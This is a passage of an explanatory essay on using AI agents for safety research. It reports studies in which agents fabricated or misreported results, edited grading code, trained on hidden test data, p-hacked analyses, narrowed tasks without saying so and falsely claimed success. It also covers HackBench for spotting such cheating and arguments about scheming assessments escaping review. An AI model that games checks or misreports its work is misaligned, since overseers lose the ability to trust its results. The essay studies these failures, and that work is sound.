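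Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. The team had told them to explore ideas for at least a set amount of time, because agents in earlier trial runs had settled on one too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the underlying cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they could not abandon an early idea. The second problem would be easier to fix, because a new agent with no memory of the failed attempts could take over. The agents could have started one themselves but rarely did.

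The team found no significant cheating. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five cases.

### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and OpenClaw may have held the agents back. A software fault restarted the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. To test whether OpenClaw explained the result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

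This agent also ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. Most of the money was gone by the time it settled on a solution to test at scale. It improved on the first agent in one respect, finding and using a dataset with natural changes in the data, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

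The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone was responsible, but better software could still help. The team had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the OpenClaw set-up using logs from the trial runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, much the same mistake the research agents had made.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, which may have affected their judgement. In a side comment in his review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That seems an unfair standard, because the agent had never seen his paper. But his main objections, to the choice of traits and the word counts, do not depend on his own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at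 a runaway pace. They published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation.

A larger study with older models had similar results. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, including interpretability, and judged none good enough for a top conference. Underpowered experiments were again a common fault. More powerful processors did not solve the problem, which is consistent with the shadow evaluations, where the agents had resources to spare.

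### Newer models on open questions

The closest test of newer models comes from the natural sciences. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, on subjects including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half of the proposals were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, and for these the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

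Nine agents, including ones running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Lee and colleagues also saw agents check their own work too leniently, backtrack too little and reduce the scope of the task without saying so.

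Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, the agents in this study received the conditions for success in writing before they started, so their failure can't come only from not knowing what reviewers want. They also had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues relaunched them up to five times if they stopped before they considered the paper complete. Even so, the agents spent an average of only about 14 hours on each paper.

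Failing a single item on the integrity checklist was enough to fail a paper. On that check alone, newer models did better. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers from the other six agents passed. GPT-6 Astra judged all the papers, including its own, which may partly explain its lead.

In both studies, people chose the question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) left that to the agent as well. During 13 development runs, he found that the topics shifted a great deal when he changed the one or two sentences describing the research area. In one run, seven of the agent's 15 computer science questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. Fujimura thinks the agent took these topics from its instructions, which limited its own storage and computing time.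 Seven of the 15 also closely matched questions from the previous run, which the agent could not see.

He then froze the instructions and reported five runs in which GPT-6.1 Sol chose a question about a social problem, investigated it and wrote a paper. AI reviewers rated all five papers at or near the standard for a conference workshop, which is lower than the main conference's. No human expert in the subjects graded them, so the ratings are weak evidence of quality. The development runs also changed several things at once. But if agents given the same instructions tend to propose the same questions, a hundred of them may investigate far fewer questions than a hundred researchers would.

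### What people added to benchmark creation

When a question has no score, researchers can sometimes build one, and they may want agents to help. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, examined how much human direction an agent needs for this. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, built sets of ten tasks for testing research agents and revised them over ten rounds. After each round, it received other agents' results on the tasks and an AI judge's assessment of the tasks. The study used a judge partly because an agent can easily make a test harder by making it impossible.

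Without human direction, the agent built a test on which Muse Spark itself scored 90 out of 100, so there was little left to measure. Li and colleagues then asked for a test of whether an AI can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's objection. Given one sentence of direction, the agent built a version on which Muse Spark still scored 84.4. Muse Spark's score fell to 43.5 when the agent worked from a detailed specification and a list of sources chosen by a person. Another company's model, which had played no part in the revisions, fell from 81 to 39.1.

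People also helped when the agent got stuck. One test asked agents to repair bugs that make a model train badly without causing an error message. Such bugs can be mistaken for findings in a safety experiment. After five rounds, Muse Spark still scored above 92, where lower is better. The researchers continued from that point twice, once without help and once with instructions to run jobs lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and judge a repair by how the program behaved. The score fell to 64.2 with the instructions, compared with 88.1 without them.

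A harder test may not be a better one, and in these experiments Muse Spark built the tests, took them and acted as judge. The comparison with an agent given no direction is also imperfect, because it rests on a single run in which the agent chose a different subject. Li and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the detailed specification and the chosen sources. The results still suggest that a person who says only "build a test for deception" should expect little more than an agent would produce unprompted. People helped by deciding what the test should contain and how to grade it.

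The AI judge caught faults that the scores could not reveal. In one version, the answers had leaked into files that the test-taker could read. In another, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university department's home page. Leaked answers and easy questions can produce the same high score, so someone has to look at the test to tell which it was.

### Locating cheating in a research transcript

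If nobody can score the research, a reviewer has to judge how the agent did it. The same study introduced HackBench, which tests whether a model can read the full record of a research run and find the exact commands the agent used to cheat. In one example, an agent edited the grading program to keep the best random seed instead of the average. In another, an agent added the hidden test data to its training data.

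HackBench contains 169 records. In 41 of them the research agent cheated of its own accord, and in the other 128 a model inserted the cheating afterwards and adjusted the later output to match. The typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which counts as cheating.

Li and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged commands that were really cheating, and recall, the share of cheating commands that the model flagged. They combined them in the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

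F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a record has one cheating command and the model flags three commands, including the right one, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1 across all the records, 64.9 out of 100, with recall of about 73 per cent and precision of about 70 per cent. Muse Wonder, another Meta model, scored 61.5, and the other six models scored below 53.

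A safety team could not rely on such a model to confirm that a piece of research is free of cheating, though it would narrow down what a person has to read. The model may also perform worse in practice than the figures suggest. Every record in HackBench contains cheating, so the test does not measure how often a model would accuse an honest agent. Li and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for the natural cases, so they may have missed cheating that it overlooked. However, they found that agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

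### Will capabilities research speed up first?

One forecast is that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because safety research has few scores to improve. A field that is ten times faster makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten years with current tools. If capabilities research sped up first, it would create the imbalance that worries Carlsmith.

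The forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then averaged these ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each area's overall score for how much it stands to gain from automation is a weighted average of its ratings. The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21.

Feedback makes the largest difference. Capabilities researchers can quickly see whether a model trains faster or scores higher, so the capabilities areas average 7.5 for feedback quality, while the safety areas average 3.4. Capabilities research also depends more on engineering and less on new insights, has more public papers and code for AI to learn from, and offers companies larger profits. A misaligned model would also have more reason to sabotage safety research than capabilities research.

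Computing power, unlike feedback, favours safety research. Extra labour does little for researchers who are waiting for enormous training runs, and safety research depends less on such runs. The forecast gives computing power and feedback the same weight, and the two nearly cancel out. On the forecaster's own ratings, computing power would need a little more than twice that weight for the two fields to come out equal.

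The forecaster spent about a week on the question and describes the model as highly uncertain, especially its weights. The model leaves out partial automation and the human bottlenecks in a project. A general advance in AI might speed up every area at almost the same time. The tenfold figure was arbitrary, but the forecaster expects the areas to reach any speed-up between two and thirty times in much the same order.

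The opposing view is that much safety work is ordinary experimental science, which AI could take over soon. Carlsmith wants to start automating with that work for this reason, and Braun expected safety research in general to gain more from agents than his own project. Anthropic's agents have since improved on published methods for ten known failures, once people had supplied the benchmarks. Even the forecast partly supports this view. It rates tests for dangerous capabilities at 5.93 and AI control, which studies how to use untrusted models safely, at 5.78. Both are higher than the 5.37 for better algorithms for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model.

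The shadow evaluations suggest that "empirical" is too broad a category. The personas question was entirely empirical and the agent did all the engineering, but it could not design experiments that answered the question. The problem was not limited to safety research, since the TabPFN paper got the lower mark. The order depends on how much of each field's progress comes from work that has a score to improve, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know this even for the development of leading AI models. The forecast is probably right about the order if capabilities research can get most of its gains from hill-climbing. But if capabilities research also depends on open questions, both fields may have to wait for the same improvement in judgement.

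Like frmsaul, the forecaster recommends defining scores for more safety problems, and also writing detailed research proposals for agents to carry out. Both would let a person make the difficult choices at the start of a project. They would also take much of that person's time, because a single sentence of direction made little difference in the Meta experiments.

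## How faster research can produce errors that nobody notices

Even a project with a clear question and a careful design can end in a wrong result that looks right. Agents produce more scores, analyses and code in a week than a person could, so more errors can occur and reviewers have less time to find each one.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

Suppose a team of agents tests 150 ways of training a small model to lie less. All 150 happen to be equally good, and each produces a model that answers honestly 60 per cent of the time. The measured score of method *i* is then

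xᵢ = μ + σzᵢ

Here μ is the true value, σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and zᵢ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. A draw exceeds 2.6 about once in 215 tries. The probability that none of 150 independent draws exceeds 2.6 is 0.9953¹⁵⁰, or about one half, so the best score is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. On a test of 200 questions, σ is about 3.5 percentage points, and the winner will appear to be honest about 69 per cent of the time.

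Real methods differ in quality, so less of the winner's lead is due to luck. If true quality and measurement noise are both normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ, the winner's measured lead over the average method is about 2.6 × √(τ² + σ²), and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. When τ and σ are both 3.5 points, the winner leads by about 13 points, and half of that lead is luck.

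The top scores in Anthropic's August study partly reflect this luck, and some agents tried to exploit it by resubmitting unchanged models. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues report that one lucky resubmission reached the top three on the leaderboard.

Retesting the winner on held-out data removes this bias, because the new score is μ + σz′, where z′ is a new draw that averages zero and did not affect the choice.

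The fresh test works only once. If the researcher runs the ten leading methods on it and reports the highest score, she is again picking the best of several noisy numbers. The best of ten draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the reported score is about five points too high. If she runs all 150 methods on the fresh test, the bias returns to the full 2.6 standard deviations. The same bias builds up more slowly when a team tests a winner, dislikes the result, resumes the search and runs the next winner on the same test.

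Testing on new questions also doesn't correct for luck in training. The winning method may have produced a more honest model than it usually does because of a favourable random seed. That model will do well on new questions too, so the researcher has to train more models with different seeds to find out whether the method works.

A test with more questions reduces the inflation that comes from luck in which questions it includes. Trying 150 methods instead of 40 raises the inflation from 2.2 to 2.6 standard deviations, but using four times as many questions halves the standard deviation. A team that can run a bigger search can therefore usually run a large enough test to offset this part of the inflation.

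### Many analyses of the same data

Researchers can also select the best of many analyses of one model's replies. In the deception experiment, the researcher might choose among three definitions of a lie, two ways to treat refusals, two sets of questions and two statistical tests, which makes 24 possible analyses. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no real effect, is 0.05 or less. If there is no real effect, one analysis planned in advance will produce a false positive 5 per cent of the time. If the 24 analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. The analyses use the same replies, so the true figure is lower, but well above 5 per cent.

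A person who had to program each analysis might try two or three, but an agent can try all the available analyses in minutes. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the low end and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88 per cent.

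The agents were asked to do something that encouraged searching through analyses, so an agent told to run one specified test should do far better. The agents sometimes adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem, because which analyses they tried depended on the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that would be impossible with human analysts. They reset the agent and run it again on many random subsamples of the data, to see whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis looks favourable. If there is no real effect, a valid p-value falls below any threshold *t* with probability *t*. By Bayes' theorem, once the agent has chosen the analysis, that probability becomes

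P(p ≤ t | chosen) = t × P(chosen | p ≤ t) / P(chosen) = λt

The correction multiplies the reported p-value by λ. For example, an agent might choose an analysis in 60 per cent of the subsamples where it looks favourable but in only 25 per cent of all subsamples. Then λ is 60/25, or 2.4, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.072, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5 per cent.

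The agents' accounts didn't reliably show whether they had selected a result. In data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. In data on the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. The correction requires many additional agent runs and assumes that the person's instructions don't depend on the results, so it can't help when a researcher looks at a chart and asks for another version.

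Some people ask AI tools for alternative analyses. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse experiments that show two groups of users different versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing days with unfavourable readings. A safety researcher could make the same mistake by asking an AI tool whether there is a good reason to leave out the one benchmark on which a method failed.

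How much an AI agent skews its analysis depends on the researcher's instructions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four models from 2025 or earlier to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. One dataset came from METR's first trial with software developers, and the agents had to decide whether AI made tasks take longer. Some agents were told the hypothesis was implausible, while others were encouraged to search for support in the manner of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. The second group supported the hypothesis more often, by 66 percentage points on METR's data and by at least 34 points on the other datasets.

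An AI auditor rejected a third of all the runs and more than half of those by the agents with the strongest encouragement. Even the runs it approved differed widely. Telling an agent only that a hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect, so a researcher's stated hopes may matter less than a request to find support for them.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a smaller shift when it asked agents to select, from defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. The share of estimates that clearly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 per cent for the other, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Some agents wrote conclusions that their estimates did not fully support. In one run, the test specified in the agent's analysis plan found no significant effect, but the agent based its conclusion on a looser counting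 rule. A researcher would have to check the tables to catch this, because the agent's summary would not reveal it.

Researchers in other fields guard against this by preregistering their analysis, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. Preregistration is less convincing for experiments on language models, because anyone can try a released model many times before registering a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the plan for a model that does not exist yet. The deception researcher would publish her prompts, her definition of a lie and her statistical test, then run them on the next release. But if the effect disappeared, she would not know whether the original finding was false or the new model was different.

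### Code that measures something else

An agent's code can also measure something other than what the researcher intended. Suppose an evaluation sends a model's replies to an AI judge, which decides whether each is harmful. Of these requests, 15 per cent time out, and the agent's code records them as "not harmful" and continues. If 20 per cent of the replies are harmful and the failures are random, the program reports 17 per cent. Now suppose a new training method makes the replies longer, and 40 per cent of the requests time out. The program reports 12 per cent, so the method appears to have made the model safer, even though 20 per cent of the replies are still harmful.

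*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes this kind of quiet failure as a regular pattern. Agents tend to write code that hides errors and returns an optimistic value, when a crash would have alerted someone. Liu gives an example from research on reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). If a bug keeps the reward at zero, the model learns nothing and behaves at random, which a researcher can mistake for a refusal to cheat.

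Some of the best-documented cases come from outside safety research. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes the faulty statistics package in OpenAI's field report. In one method, the agent had replaced a control parameter with its reciprocal. The researchers found a separate bug in the calculation only when they ran a test on thousands of synthetic datasets with known answers. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes another project, in which an agent left out a term for the release of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from a damaged material. As a result, the program overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. The agent expressed no doubt about its work, and automated checks alone did not find the error.

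The test with synthetic data would also suit safety experiments. A researcher could write 1,000 replies, of which 300 are lies, and check that the program reports 30 per cent, then repeat the test with 100 lies and with 600. She could also disconnect the judge and check that the program stops. These tests don't require her to understand every line of the code, which is useful if an agent wrote it and she has only skimmed it.

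Such faults are hard to detect from a finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI classifier could spot bad practice in work by automated research systems. Given only the paper, the classifier was right about data leakage in 45.5 per cent of cases and about selective reporting of the best results in 53.5 per cent, both close to chance. With the code and logs, these figures rose to 80 and 70 per cent, but it still wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound work.

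Tools that read only the code are unreliable on code for training AI models, the kind of code that matters most here. When *scicode-lint* checked code from published papers, 62 per cent of its warnings were correct overall, but only 11 per cent of those about training code were. An AI model judged which warnings were correct, so both figures are approximate.

### The argument of Bowkis and colleagues

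A reviewer with the right records could find most of the errors described so far, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with errors that survive careful review. They imagine a company that uses its present AI agents to study whether the next generation is safe. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new system is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research.

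The argument starts from the fuzzy tasks behind such an assessment, like judging how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a far more capable one, and how much weight to give the test alongside other evidence. If people's judgement on these questions is systematically flawed, agents that learn from it will repeat the flaws, and human reviewers are unlikely to notice them.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to tasks whose results are easy to check. If an agent writes a faster training program, anyone can time it without relying on the agent's report. Carlsmith is similarly optimistic about most experimental safety research, but a commenter on his essay objected that repeatable experiments can still mislead. In the commenter's example, two methods measure how quickly the brain reabsorbs a chemical signal. One gives about one millisecond and the other gives ten milliseconds.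 Both results are repeatable, but one method rests on a wrong assumption about what it measures.

Carlsmith replied that someone has to think of this explanation, but once they have, an experiment can usually test it. The commenter answered that this helps only if somebody raises the problem. A person can check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing something, but a report that nothing is missing gives them nothing specific to check. Carlsmith thinks researchers in every science will face this difficulty and have good commercial reasons to solve it. That is a reason to expect better AI reviewers eventually, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody raises today.

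Bowkis and colleagues next argue that training makes errors harder to see. Developers train models partly on human approval, which penalises the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, 80 of which reviewers would notice. If training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, then 28 errors remain, and reviewers will miss 20 of them. Reviewers now find 8 errors instead of 80, so they may conclude that training removed 90% of the errors, when it removed only 72%.

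Developers' own tests show that agents sometimes misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. The developers caught these cases, so the results don't show that such errors escape review.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the tested model can read the name. A reviewer might check the questions and the scoring carefully without looking at the file name. This mistake is easy to fix once someone knows about it, and reviewers may learn to look for others like it.

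The volume of research adds to the problem. If agents raise a team's output from 20 papers a year to 200 and the error rate stays the same, there will be ten times as many wrong papers. Unless the team finds more reviewers, each paper will get a tenth of the review time. Agents may also start to design the measures of safety as well as improve scores on them. A flaw in a measure would then affect every later study that used it.

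The most speculative possibility is that a method for aligning a superintelligent system might depend on concepts that no human understands, in which case reviewers could not find its errors. Current research is not close to this, since Wen and colleagues could understand even the method they called alien.

Most sciences survive undetected errors because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give up the idea, and the delay harmed nobody. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a company could deploy a dangerous AI system because of a wrong assessment before anyone corrected it. An undetected error is less worrying in an experiment on a two-billion-parameter model, which other groups can repeat for years, but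 the problem becomes urgent when a company relies on such experiments to decide whether to release a powerful system.

### Ten studies that share one flaw

Errors do the most damage when many studies share them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, they will all mislead.

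Suppose ten papers test a system that is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper's central assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the assumption is true, the paper's experiment will give a reassuring result with probability 0.8 for a safe system and 0.4 for a scheming one. If it is false, the experiment cannot tell the two apart, and the probability is 0.8 either way. Suppose also that all ten results are reassuring.

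If each paper depends on a separate assumption, a scheming system passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.44. One reassuring paper is then 0.8/0.44, or about 1.82, times as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Ten reassuring papers are together about 395 times as likely, which lowers the probability of scheming from 50 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

If all ten papers depend on the same assumption, a scheming system passes all of them with probability

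0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108

A safe system does so with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, only ten times as high. The probability of scheming is therefore still about 9 per cent. Each paper is as strong on its own as before, but together they leave a risk more than 35 times as large. A hundred more papers of the same type would hardly reduce it, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false.

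Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written papers to share more flaws than human-written ones, because copies of a model have the same weights and training data. In tests by Bertran and colleagues, however, copies of the same model still made very different choices when they analysed data. That variety helps protect against an unlucky choice of analysis, but not against a flawed dataset or definition of a lie that every agent accepts.

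Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying whether agents could instead condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people have time to check.

### What cheap experiments can buy

People make most of these errors too. Bertran and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 29 human teams analysed the same data on football referees. Twenty found significant evidence of bias against dark-skinned players, and nine did not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that AI reviewers who read the code behind papers in Nature-family journals found bugs, leaked test data and methods that differed from the published description. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes analyses that accidentally used simulated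 data instead of real data, an error that human reviewers had missed.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, but claim that errors in AI-generated research will be harder to find. They support this with reasoning and examples, not a measured comparison. Agents could also carry out replications, which researchers have often skipped because the work is tedious.

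Some of the necessary checks now take very little computing or researcher time. In the August study, each method trained for half an hour, so testing 150 methods took about 75 processor-hours. Training the winner 12 more times with new seeds would add six processor-hours, or 8 per cent. Using 12 seeds instead of three would halve the uncertainty from random differences in training. Agents can also write the code for ablations that a researcher would once have left out.

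Some teams already use agents for this purpose. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about their own behaviour, used Claude Code to write code, propose control experiments and audit the paper's claims. For *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, the author had Claude write programs that recalculate 52 numerical claims from the published data. These programs can catch a wrong number in the text but can't be used to check whether the AI judge scored the replies correctly, so the author also released scores from human readers. Bertran and colleagues recommend a broader use, in which researchers publish the full range of results that different agents obtain, along with their prompts.

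These examples show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Cheap experiments can just as easily be used to extend a search. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the runs in their test of the system's components, and the agents in the shadow evaluations left credit unspent instead of running larger experiments.

Repeating an experiment with the same code also repeats its bugs. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents instead write new code from the methods described in social-science papers. When the results differ, another agent compares the two programs to look for the cause, which may be that the original paper misdescribes its code or that the first agent misread the method. In the safety evaluation, new code written from the described method might reveal that the original program counted failed requests as harmless, but it would not reveal a bad definition of harm.

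## Fast iteration against internal and peer review

Replication and automated checks catch some errors, but other people still have to decide whether to believe a result. Researchers using agents can have the result of a safety experiment ready for others to judge within days. Whether the result then goes to internal or peer review affects how long it waits and what its readers look for.

### Five routes for one result

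Suppose the researcher has found a training change that makes a small model lie less. She can send her colleagues an internal memo, post the result on a forum such as LessWrong, publish it on her company's blog, upload it to a preprint server such as arXiv, or submit it to a conference. Researchers share many results in several of these ways in turn. The delays below are rough estimates, measured from when the write-up is finished.

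| Route | Delay | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | Hours to days | Colleagues, often on the same team | Whether the result is plausible enough to act on |
| Forum post | None to a few days | Moderators first, then any reader | Moderators check that the post suits the site, and readers check whatever interests them |
| Company blog | Days to weeks | Colleagues and managers | Accuracy, confidential information and the company's reputation |
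| Preprint | A few days | The server's moderators | Topic and basic form, not whether the result is right |
| Conference | Four to five months | A few outside researchers | Originality, significance and the main arguments |

Only the conference has outsiders assess the argument before accepting the work. But according to Kirgis and colleagues, NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line. A reviewer might object to the researcher's definition of a lie but would probably not discover that her sorting program counts empty replies as honest.

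Internal review can be more thorough because colleagues have the code, though outsiders rarely learn what they checked. Chen and colleagues thank ten people for feedback on the August study without saying what any of them read or objected to. In Kwa's imagined METR project, internal review takes eight days.

Conference review takes much longer. NeurIPS closes submissions in May and announces decisions in September, about 18 weeks later. In that time, a team could finish 63 consecutive 48-hour searches like those in the August study. The team may build on the first result many times before reviewers accept it.

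### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose agents raise a team's output to four results a week, and its reviewers can check 2.5. The backlog grows by 1.5 results a week. After ten weeks, 15 results are waiting, and a new one waits six weeks (15/2.5) for review. After a year, the backlog is 78 results and the wait is 31 weeks.

Delays grow even before output exceeds capacity. In the simplest queueing model, results arrive at random and the time each review takes also varies at random. If *a* results arrive each week and reviewers can check *c*, the average time from arrival to completed review is

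W = 1 / (c − a) weeks

If reviewers can handle 2.5 results a week, a team that produces two a week waits two weeks on average for a review. If the team produces 2.4 a week, the average wait rises to ten weeks, even though the reviewers can still keep up.

Reviewers would have to work 1.6 times as fast to keep up with four results a week. At their current pace and standards, they can check 62.5 per cent of the results, and the rest must wait or go out unchecked. To close the gap, the team can produce less, find more reviewers, or spend less time reviewing each result.

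### A software company under pressure to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had issued a "2x" mandate to raise their output with AI. The developers submitted code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, so AI review partly replaced human review.

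Developers merged changes, and later reverted (undid) them, at about the same rates as before. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests merged as often as others, although they changed about 56 per cent more lines. They also took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. Human reviewers left about 9 per cent more comments on them but did not ask for more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think reviewers commented more because they were more engaged, not because the authors had more to fix.

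Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many changes. It did not get through the extra work by reviewing faster.

The flat revert rate is fairly reassuring for software, because a bad change tends to fail a test or annoy a customer, and someone then undoes it. But a bug in a safety experiment can be mistaken for a finding. The team would then have no reason to revert anything, and its revert rate would look as good as the company's. Safety researchers can therefore learn more from the study about how an organisation behaves under pressure than about how many errors it lets through.

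Public code from AI developers is closer to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, an October 2026 analysis, measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request at 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs.

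That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. The review rate fell below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation. Their rate had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so they already worked with less review than most.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people wrote pull requests with AI help, open-source projects closed most of them without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. People may choose AI help for small, safe changes, which would partly explain these results.

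In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand a pull request or guide their own review. Between 39 and 46 per cent had it draft comments that a person then handled, and between 13 and 23 per cent let it comment on its own. A quarter used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. AI comments also create work for people, since 89 per cent of developers checked whether they were valid. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests leads people to use AI for review.

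*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three cases in which agents carried out alignment research. Each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, and people who read through the logs often got a biased or incorrect impression of what had happened. A team that reviews 2.5 pull requests a week would need 80 weeks to review 200, so it has to rely on summaries or samples. Arcadia Impact's experience suggests that skimming the logs is a poor substitute for a full review.

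### How much NeurIPS reviewers disagree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave some of its submissions to two separate committees. Summarising the results, Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions. They also report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if NeurIPS had repeated the process.

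The last two figures are consistent because conferences reject most papers. Suppose two committees each accept 24 of the same 100 papers and disagree about 24. Each has then accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its list. If both had chosen 24 papers at random, they would have disagreed about roughly 36 (2 × 0.24 × 0.76 × 100). The committees agreed more than chance would predict, but different reviewers could easily have rejected an accepted paper.

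These experiments measured whether committees agreed, not whether they were right. Two committees can both accept a paper whose code contains a bug, or disagree about a correct paper because one finds it dull. Acceptance or rejection is therefore only weak evidence of whether a safety result is true.

Acceptance is even less informative when papers can be produced quickly. If an AI system's papers each have a 5 per cent chance of acceptance and its developer submits 40, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. The developer can then announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections. Some developers have disclosed more than their successes. The AI company Sakana reported submitting three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

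### Submissions, AI-written reviews and the rules

Conferences were already short of suitable reviewers. NeurIPS's main track received about 15,700 submissions in 2024 and about 21,600 in 2025, an increase of nearly 40 per cent. Kirgis and colleagues explain that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and that growth has made the matches worse, with more papers going to people who are inexperienced or work in another area.

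Some reviewers use AI to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. Detection software makes mistakes, and a reviewer may have read the paper carefully and used AI only for the wording. But an author who gets such a review cannot tell whether a person examined the argument.

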